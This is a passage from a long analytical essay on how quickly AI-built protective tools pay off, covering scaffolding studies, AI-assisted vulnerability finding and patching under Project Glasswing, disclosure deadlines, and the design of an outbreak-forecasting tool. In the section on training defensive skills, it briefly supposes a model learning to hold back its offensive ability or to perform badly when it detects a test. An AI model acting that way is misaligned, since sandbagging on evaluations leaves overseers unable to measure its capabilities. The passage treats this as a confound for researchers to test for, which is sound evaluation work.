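*Humains-Junior* (2025) tested a standard prompt that imposed a reasoning structure on two successive models. The prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's factual accuracy from 78.7 to 81.3 percent. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 74.3 percent without the prompt and 74.0 percent with it. The new model did not beat the old one with its prompt, but the prompt no longer helped. This illustrates that whether a new model outperforms an old one with a tool is a separate question from whether the tool still helps the new model. It doesn't settle either question, because each model answered only 100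 questions and chance alone could produce differences of this size.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found a much larger gain. They had a strong model write scaffolding, which they call a harness, for a weaker one. The tasks tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. For example, if Ann leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them while she is out, where will she look first? The strong model was given 195 questions with their answers and could revise its harness without limit. The researchers then tested the result on all 3,900 questions. The best harness raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49 to 91 percent.

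Most of that improvement came from moving work out of the weaker model and into ordinary program code, which tracked who had seen what, sent each type of question down its own path and enforced the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the best harnesses used fixed rules that exploited the way the questions were built. Real outbreak reports are much less regular, so a tool for health officials would probably gain less. Gemini-3.5-flash, which was better at the tasks to begin with, also gained less from its harnesses. A comparison of only two models is thin evidence, but it fits the worry that specialised help is worth less as models improve.

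*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the worry that stronger models depend less on their scaffolding and found that it did not hold in general. Starace, who had predicted that it would, ran five current models with three kinds of scaffolding on GAIA, a set of office-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. On the easier questions, the scores of the three leading models did vary less with scaffolding than those of the weakest model. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffolding moved the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, by 28 percentage points, more than for any other model.

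That figure leaves out attempts spoiled by a software defect. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points, smaller than the 20 points for Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model in the test. The simplest scaffolding also came with different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace ran every model with its extended reasoning mode switched off, and a model that plans by itself may gain less from scaffolding that makes it plan.

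In *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests models on long software upgrades, changing the scaffolding barely affected the leading model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.3 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 32.2 percent with another. Weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did 7.9 points better with the second scaffold, while Qwen3.6-Plus did 4.3 points worse. A project that has tuned its scaffolding to one model may therefore have to redo some of that work when it switches to another.

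The results for Opus in the two benchmarks may be compatible. Starace's large gap was between a basic loop and scaffolding that plans first, whereas *RoadmapBench* compared two well-developed systems. A strong model may still need decent scaffolding but gain little from refining it further. Neither study used scaffolding specialised for one job or followed a working tool from one model to the next, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support a standard estimate of how long the gain from specialised scaffolding lasts. A project would do better to rerun its own test questions whenever a new model appears, once with its scaffolding and once without.

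### Work that is cheaper later

Automation can also make a project's work easier to repeat. In the study by Qian and colleagues, no engineer wrote the harness that nearly doubled the weaker model's score. In 2023 a project could have built a strategy around people good at scaffolding, but by 2026 a model could do a fair amount of that work if somebody supplied the questions and answers.

Lower future costs weaken the case for acting now but don't remove it. Suppose doctors would charge $300,000 to grade a collection of outbreak reports today, but a year from now a model will be able to do most of the grading and the price will fall to $30,000. A project that pays today spends an extra $270,000 to have the graded reports 12 months earlier, or $22,500 a month. That could be worth the money just before a pandemic, but wasteful for a tool whose users won't be ready for two years.

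Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that some work should wait until it takes little effort. They suggest concentrating instead on tasks that AI will take longer to automate, such as those that need human input or experiments limited by how fast cells grow. A model may soon write a decent interface for the outbreak tool in an afternoon, but it can't shorten a six-month trial in which officials use the tool during a real flu season.

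Work can also become obsolete before it produces anything. The paper's example is older machine-translation systems, which deep learning replaced. A team two years into improving one of those systems would have had little to carry over. The paper recommends aiming for gains that come soon, since the near future is easier to predict, and preferring good datasets to scaffolding for a particular model. The harness experiment supports the second recommendation, because the labelled questions were the only ingredient the strong model could not make for itself.

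### Gains that compound and gains that fade

So far $A$ has applied to a single version of a tool. A gain can grow over several versions if the work on each one uses what people learned from the last. Suppose the outbreak tool is in use in month 10 with the project and month 14 without it. The second version normally takes another ten months, so without the project it arrives in month 24. With the project, officials spend the four extra months correcting the tool's mistakes, which cuts the second version's development from ten months to eight. It arrives in month 18, and the lead grows from four months to six.

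The lead disappears if a new general model in month 16 already does everything planned for the second version, because the officials would then get the better capability in month 16 with or without the project. Any good they did with the tool between months 10 and 14 remains, but the project has no further effect on when the capability arrives.

Vaintrob hopes for a stronger kind of compounding, in which early tools help produce their replacements. If an early forecasting system speeds up research on forecasting, its successor arrives sooner, so the first tool has a lasting effect even after people stop using it. She also expects small applications to build skills and show investors that people want such tools. Forethought is more cautious in its appendices, where it says that compounding won't go on forever but may preserve the gain long enough to matter.

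The corrections in the example help the second version only if its developers can get them, and officials may not be allowed to share reports that contain patients' details. A project that wants its lead to last should settle those permissions before officials start using the tool, and it should publish what it can before its money runs out. Another team could then train on the graded reports, whatever general model it uses.

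## Whether protection arrives before the threat, tested on cyber defence

Premise 4 is that the gain comes when it matters. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't estimate how likely a small speed-up is to make protection arrive before the threat, but one can do so by extending the timing condition from the DNA-screening example.

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the threat has arrived by date $x$. Suppose protection takes effect at date $p_0$ without a project and at an earlier date $p_1$ with it, counting the time people need to act on the tool. The project raises the chance of being ready by

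$$G = F(p_0) - F(p_1).$$

If the threat is equally likely to come at any time in the next 24 months, and the project brings protection forward from month 12 to month 9, the chance of having protection in time rises by 3/24, from 50 to 62.5 percent.

| When the threat could come | Protection moves | Ready without the project | Ready with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 24 | From month 12 to 9 | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
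| Months 6 to 12 | From month 12 to 9 | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| Months 12 to 18 | From month 12 to 9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Months 0 to 24 | From month 26 to 23 | 0% | 4% | 4 |
| Months 0 to 24 | From month 30 to 27 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If new information narrows the threat to months 6 to 12, the same three-month speed-up is worth 50 points. If it narrows the threat to any other half-year, the speed-up is worth nothing, because protection arrives too late even with it or early enough without it. The average over the four half-years is still 12.5 points. Knowing the date more precisely therefore doesn't make speed-ups more valuable on average, but it lets a funder see which ones to pay for.

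In software security, each flaw has its own threat date, because defenders must repair it before attackers exploit it. $G$ therefore becomes the share of flaws that defenders repair in time only because they started earlier. AI companies ran an approximate test of this in 2026, when they gave defenders powerful models before releasing them to everyone else.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

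Defenders must find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a repair (a *patch*) and get the patch installed on the machines that run the software, while attackers can skip the last two steps.

Suppose that finding a certain flaw takes either side 200 days, confirming it takes 10, writing the patch 20 and installing it everywhere 60. If both sides start on the same day, attackers know about the flaw for 90 days before everyone is protected. Now suppose AI cuts the search to one day for both sides. Attackers still know about the flaw for 90 days, only much sooner. If $c$, $r$ and $i$ are the times for confirming, repairing and installing, and defenders get the search tool $L$ days before attackers do, the period of exposure is

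$$E = \max(0,\; c + r + i - L).$$

The search time is no longer in the formula, so a faster way to find flaws protects people only through $L$, the *defenders' lead*, the time during which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. In the example, a lead of 30 days cuts the exposure to 60 days, and a lead of 90 days removes it. Shortening any of the later steps helps just as much, even if there is no lead.

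By 2025 machines could do the first three steps under favourable conditions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August of that year. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for those.

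Finding and fixing flaws is easier in a contest than in ordinary practice. The organisers knew where most of the flaws were and could score a patch automatically, whereas a patch to a real open-source project needs the approval of a *maintainer*, one of the often unpaid people who look after the project. Google used two systems on real projects, Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender to repair them. In October 2025 it reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers had checked each fix before it was submitted.

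In July 2025 Google also said that Big Sleep, helped by intelligence about attackers' activity, had found a flaw in the database software SQLite that was known only to attackers, who were preparing to use it. Outsiders can't check what the attackers would have done, but if Big Sleep had found the flaw a few weeks later, they could plausibly have used it first.

### What defenders did with a head start

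In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. According to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

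The model greatly sped up the search for flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times. According to a progress report in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after one month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

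Organisations that own their code could act on these results quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Business customers of Claude Security, which uses a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own code.

Later totals are much larger but harder to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added about 5,500. More than 33,000 of these had been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organisations supplied the partners' figures and that they had released over 9,300 patches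 so far. One patch can repair several flaws, so dividing 9,300 by the number of flaws would understate the share repaired. The organisations that supplied figures may also have been those with the best results.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, which lets defenders use GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's list of the first recipients of its support for defenders includes Socket and Semgrep, which protect the outside components that programmers build into their software, and Calif and Trail of Bits (the runner-up in DARPA's contest), which combine frontier models with human experts. OpenAI asks further applicants for a record of repairing flaws as well as finding them. The list doesn't show how much the recipients repaired, so most of the evidence on results comes from Anthropic.

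### Where the repairs pile up

The most detailed figures concern open-source software and come from a dashboard where Anthropic publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May. Comparing them with the November version (Anthropic, 2026) shows how they changed over 164 days.

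| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 | 399 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day in that period, and maintainers patched about three. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The six outside security firms checking them for Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376 and judged 94 percent of those to be real. More than 31,000 still awaited outside review, although Anthropic had sent some findings straight to maintainers without it. According to the dashboard, human review limits how fast reports go out, but repair appears to be slower still.

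Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for responding, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The first reason has since weakened, because the share of reported flaws with a known patch had risen only from 6 to 12 percent by November, although new reports held that share down.

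Some press coverage made the gap look even worse than it was. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared the 97 patches with more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which were in the partners' own software. The 97 patches were all for open-source projects, out of 1,596 flaws reported there.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a more careful criticism. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard showed 629. The ledger's count had risen by only 15 since September, while the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. VulnCheck also searched public records and found 442 officially catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, so the ledger probably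 misses many repairs. Even if 629 is correct, seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

VulnCheck also questions the 94 percent. Anthropic offers maintainers of important open-source projects a free scanner that sends them its findings without prior human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 of these reports. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had nine left to assess. One project is a small sample, and the outside firms had not filtered those reports. The firms also use a different standard from the maintainers, counting a bug as real even if the maintainer does not intend to fix it. But maintainers do the repairs, so their judgement is a better measure of how much useful work a report creates.

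Bruce Schneier, a security expert, welcomed the discoveries in June but found it strange that so few had led to patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has since published some of those details. The ledger also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each listed finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details. The fingerprints don't reveal how dangerous the hidden findings are, so his objection still has some force.

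### How long the lead lasts

The lead ends when attackers can use a comparable model, most likely an open-weight one, because no supplier can take it back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder adds that these open models cost much less to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards.

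If the lag was four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, it would end between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The first partners would have had a lead of the full four to seven months. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These organisations would have had a lead of roughly two to five months. Security teams that first got a Mythos model in October would have had a month at best.

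These dates assume that Mythos Preview was no harder to match than earlier models, but it may have been. The Decoder reported on a later evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart of Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. This doesn't contradict AISI's earlier estimate, because a wide gap in scores can be a short gap in time when the leading models improve quickly, but it suggests that the lead could have lasted beyond the summer.

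AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI also restricted the cyber version of its model, so defenders may have kept their lead even though Anthropic was no longer the only company with such a model. But each additional company with one could release it without adequate safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

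Four to seven months is probably long enough to patch a single flaw and install the patch. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, which would leave at least three months for installation. But that average may be too optimistic. In May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and if the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slow ones.

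The lead is much too short to patch all the flaws. At the pace of May to November, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, even if nobody reported another one. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or concern bugs that nobody will ever fix, and some repairs weren't counted. But it would have to be about six times smaller for maintainers to clear it in seven months. Most of the delay is waiting, since a repair can take only two weeks once somebody starts on it. An extra month of lead would let maintainers patch about 100 more flaws at the same pace, while doubling their capacity for a year would let them patch 1,200 more.

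A patch also protects only the machines that install it, and none of Anthropic's figures show how many do. Oracle has moved to monthly security patches, and one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But a hospital still has to test each patch and find a time to restart its machines, so releasing more patches can move the backlog from maintainers to users.

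Attackers had so far made little use of the flaws that had become public. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The patches may have come in time, or attackers may have had easier methods. The finding is only weak evidence about the thousands of reported flaws whose details are still secret.

### Setting a deadline for the threat

People who find a software flaw traditionally report it privately to the maintainer and publish the details after 90 days, which gives the maintainer a reason to fix it quickly. Anthropic followed this rule, but from 1 January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and all others after 45 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). The company says the assumptions behind the 90-day rule no longer hold, because AI now helps write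 patches faster and different models increasingly find the same flaws.

VulnCheck's figures fit the claim about rediscovery. The ledger showed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. The increase was probably less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. Still, if several friendly researchers have found a flaw, an attacker could find it too.

A deadline deliberately brings the threat forward, and whether that helps depends on the maintainer. Suppose attackers would find a flaw on their own on day 120. If a diligent maintainer has the patch installed everywhere by day 50, private reporting would expose nobody, but publishing the flaw on day 30 would expose users for 20 days. Without a deadline, a slow maintainer would take until day 200, exposing users for 80 days. If the day-30 deadline gets that maintainer to finish by day 50, the exposure falls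 to 20 days.

Shorter deadlines only work if maintainers can speed up, and judging by the queue, many can't without help. Anthropic says it will suggest fixes where it can and send maintainers no more reports than they can handle. It also says it will agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the definitions of internet protocols. The new policy doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from the free scanner, and Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to them.

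### The same skill in attackers' hands

A model that can find software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit. Defenders have some advantages. They can check new code before anyone uses it, and when they fix a flaw in a shared program, everyone who installs the update benefits. But attackers may need only one flaw that defenders missed. If a system has 20 serious flaws and each has a 90 percent chance of being repaired in time, the chance that at least one remains is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. So even if defenders repair 90 percent of serious flaws, most systems can remain open to an attacker who can find the rest.

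Mythos Preview also wasn't a defensive project in the sense that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train it on security tasks, and its cyber skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. The same progress therefore created both the threat and the protection. Anthropic could still choose who got the model first, and that choice gave defenders their lead. A company that owns a frontier model can do this alone, but only until someone else releases a comparable one.

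Secrecy also slowed the defenders. The partners' first agreement required them to keep their findings inside the programme, so for the first weeks part of the lead was of no use to anyone outside the group. In May Anthropic changed the terms to let the partners share findings and tools with maintainers, regulators and the public, as Quartz (2026) reported.

A government can also interrupt the lead. In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5, to vetted defenders. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to withdraw it, according to the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Defenders later regained access to Mythos models, and by October Anthropic was offering them through three levels of vetting. Security teams can apply for the level that covers defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the level that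 covers authorised attack tests. The least restricted level covers testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members. Safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cyber work for everyone else, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

### Training defensive skills selectively

Access controls can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. Developers could instead try to make a model much better at defence while barely improving its ability to attack. Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, offers researchers grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits to work on this and other safety problems. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* proposes the hypothesis that sorting reports, detecting intrusions and strengthening systems mostly help defenders,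 while exploiting flaws and evading detection mostly help attackers.

The proposed experiment trains a model on defensive skills and then measures how much it improves at defensive and offensive tasks. Suppose its defensive score rises from 40 to 60 and its offensive score from 30 to 35. The offensive score may have risen less only because the training taught the model to hold back its offensive skills, or to perform badly when it detects a test, so the larger defensive gain would not be enough to show that the training had worked.

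Researchers could test this by giving the original model and the defensively trained one the same further training in attack. If the original then scores 45 on offence and the defensively trained model scores 58, the defensive training has also helped attackers, by 13 points. If they score 45 and 47, most of the defensive advantage is real. Thinking Machines treats this as an open question and proposes the experiment in its announcement, without reporting a result.

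The hypothesis is more plausible for the later steps of the repair chain than for the earlier ones. Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and so does confirming them, since attackers also want to know which reports are real. Writing a patch that maintainers will accept, testing that it breaks nothing else and installing it on thousands of machines mostly help defenders, and these steps also have the longest queues. A small project that built tools for them could speed up protection without owning a frontier model or finding any new flaws, although maintainers and system administrators would still have to use the tools.

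## The parts to build, worked through on a forecasting tool

A forecasting tool is a good example to work through because one organisation can build every part of it around a rented or open model, and its forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The imagined customer is again a health ministry that wants early warning of dangerous outbreaks.

### What a project supplies at each stage

Most projects have to use the model as it is, and better learning algorithms or architectures would help dangerous applications as well as protective ones. If a team discovered how to train models equally well on half the data, its outbreak forecasts would improve, but so would other people's ability to design viruses with AI, and the ministry would need the forecasts more urgently.

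A project can do much more to turn the model into a system that forecasts well, by supplying a task evaluation, data, scaffolding and further training. The evaluation should come first, because without a score the team can't tell whether anything else is helping. The team then turns the system into an application by connecting it to the ministry's reports and adding an interface. Whether the application is used regularly depends on the officials.

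The project can also pay others to do some of this. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that a prize for better benchmarks might be worth more than collecting data directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) uses $175,000 a year in prizes to attract developers to its FutureEval benchmark, where their bots compete to answer questions about future events. Many of the developers also tell Metaculus how they built their bots, so its tournaments provide rare public evidence of which parts of a forecasting tool work.

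### Turning a worry into a question

Suppose an official asks a forecasting tool, "Will bird flu be a problem this winter?" The question is vague enough that people could still disagree about the answer in spring, after winter is over. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that would propose several precise versions of such a question, perhaps let the user choose among them, and forecast each one.

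One version might be, "Will the ministry confirm at least ten human cases of H5N1 between 1 December and 28 February?" It has a threshold, a deadline and a source that will settle it. But if nine people fall ill and all nine die, the answer is no, even though the official was right to worry. The tool should point out what the precise question leaves out and offer a second one, perhaps about deaths. Forethought suggests a starter project of collecting ordinary questions, each paired with a set of precise ones that help to answer it. The collection would be useful whatever model the tool ran on.

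Precise wording doesn't help if nobody gathers the facts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried a commercial tool that its maker, FutureSearch, had given him access to. He asked it whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The tool read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 percent. One of its reasons was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a halving would be hard to prove even if it happened.

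### Scoring the answer

The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

The score can serve as a training signal because, on average, a forecaster does best by giving an honest probability. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

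$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening. A forecast of 0.8 then scores 0.16 on average, while forecasts of 0.6 and 1.0 both score 0.20. A developer can therefore reward a model for a low score without teaching it to hedge or exaggerate.

Training on the Brier score works less well for rare disasters. If an outbreak has a 1 percent chance of becoming a pandemic, a tool that forecasts zero scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one that forecasts 1 percent, so the training does little to teach the tool to distinguish the two. A ministry would care a great deal about the difference. A project that works on catastrophes should also use a logarithmic score, which gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens.

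### Collecting data without leaking the answers

Questions about the future are the fairest test, but the team has to wait for the answers. The team can get faster feedback from a *backtest*, in which the tool uses only what people knew beforehand to forecast events that have already happened. Either way, software can write most of the questions. The system in *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,047 a day, removes the poor ones and balances the rest by subject. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to make training questions from daily news.

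In a backtest, search can leak answers to the tool. Suppose the question is whether a country will report its first case by 31 March, and the tool is allowed to read only articles published before 21 March. A newspaper posts an article on 20 March and updates it on 2 April to mention the first case. If the search engine still dates the article 20 March, the tool will read the answer, and its output will look like a correct forecast.

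A few leaks can make a forecasting tool look more accurate than it is. A system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records (lower is better). Metaculus notes that the system's developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. If leaks revealed the answers to 3 percent of the questions, a tool no better than the superforecasters would show the same lead.

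The model's memory is the other source of leaks. A model that read about an event during training can't forecast it fairly, and telling it to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't help much. Metaculus cites a study that measured a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models only pretended not to know. Each new model spoils some of the old questions, because its training data run past the dates when they were settled. The lasting assets are an archive of dated documents and the machinery that keeps producing new questions.

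### Finding evidence and combining forecasts

To answer the bird-flu question, the tool might start with a *base rate*, which is how often similar events happened in the past. If 3 of the last 20 winters brought ten or more human cases, the base rate is 15 percent. The tool would then look for reasons to adjust that figure, such as outbreaks on poultry farms. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots have a similar effect. According to its report on the spring 2026 tournament, before giving a number, each bot must write down what happens if nothing changes, then sketch one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes".

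Search greatly improves a model's forecasts. In one live test that Metaculus cites, removing it made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. Letting the model choose each search based on the last one's results also works better than a single round. Much of the model's advantage over people comes from checking sources that people rarely have the patience to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the company Preseen, describes Preseen's bot reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

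The tool can then repeat the whole process several times and average the results. Suppose three runs give 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which average 0.067. Their mean forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04. For any set of $n$ forecasts with mean $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-o)^2 = (\bar p - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2,$$

so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasts do on average. It can still lose to the best single run, as it does here, but nobody knows beforehand which run that will be. Averaging achieves nothing if every run makes the same mistake, which is why some developers mix models from different companies.

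Adding weak forecasters to a team makes its forecasts worse. Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In spring 2026 the best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

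Finally, the team can correct a consistent bias. If events the tool rates 90 percent likely happen only 80 percent of the time, a simple formula fitted to past forecasts can lower its probabilities. In Metaculus's data, this correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

### Training on outcomes

A project with enough settled questions can also train the model itself. The model makes a forecast, and the training program scores it against the outcome and adjusts the model to make better-scoring forecasts more likely. Nobody has to label the data by hand. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved the Brier score of an open model, Qwen3-32B, by 27 percent, and that the trained model then beat a model from the same family seven times its size. The researchers' company, Lightning Rod, sells forecasting technology.

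Later studies also trained models to look for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used just over 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The trained model made 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8, and its stated probabilities matched outcomes 30 to 40 percent better. It scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. With 265 questions, that gap is far too small to show which model is better, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

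Forecasting questions with known outcomes are scarce, so *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by having it forecast each event on several dates before the outcome. An outbreak that ended in March could provide training examples from December, January and February. This training cut the model's Brier scores by about 14 percent on each of two tests.

These gains are for fairly small open models, and Metaculus judges that most such models still fall short of the best general ones. A ministry that asks a few questions a week would probably do better to rent a frontier model. Training makes more sense for a tool that updates thousands of forecasts a day or has to run on the ministry's own computers because the reports are confidential.

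### Explaining the answer

Suppose the tool raises its bird-flu forecast from 15 to 40 percent overnight. An official can't do much with the number alone, but if the tool also shows that the rise comes from two reports of sick farm workers in one province, the official can call the province. Forethought would also have the tool explain how the precise question it answers differs from what the user had in mind, and warn when a question is in an area where its record is weak.

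Averaging forecasts makes it harder to explain the result honestly. If the tool takes the median of seven forecasts, each run reached its forecast through different reasoning, and a model that summarises the runs afterwards can produce a neat argument that appears in none of them. Showing the range of forecasts and the main disagreement between them would be safer.

A project that starts now also has to compete with finished products. In Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Metaculus's director of product demonstrates Autocast, which lets people ask for a forecast on almost anything. Another general-purpose tool would add little, but one that works with a ministry's confidential data might add more.

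### How the tools compare with people

AI forecasters improved rapidly in 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the Pros in each tournament that compared them:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
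| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In both 2026 tournaments, the Pros' lead was small enough to be due to chance. Individual Pros still did well, and in the summer tournament four of the ten beat every bot.

A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters and the latest models had answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was.

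Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. Someone who copied it would have ranked near the top. High scores on market questions are therefore weak evidence that a tool can forecast an outbreak that nobody is betting on. The other questions, which software generates from databases, don't have this problem, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May.

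Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes that AI has reached parity. The firm, which sells superforecasters' work, says it hasn't found AI to be their equal in its client work, though it admits its sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's reports that Pros led "by a large margin", which was true of the 2025 results but not of the 2026 ones.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also took second and fifth place. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

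These contests often don't test the kinds of questions that matter most for preventing catastrophes. A minister deciding whether to close poultry markets needs a *conditional* forecast of how many people will fall ill if the markets close and how many if they stay open. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because governments may close markets mainly when an outbreak is already severe. Closures would then be associated with more illness even if they reduce it.

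The institute is trying to measure this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real outbreak. A game is much simpler than a country, but it may show how much worse AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

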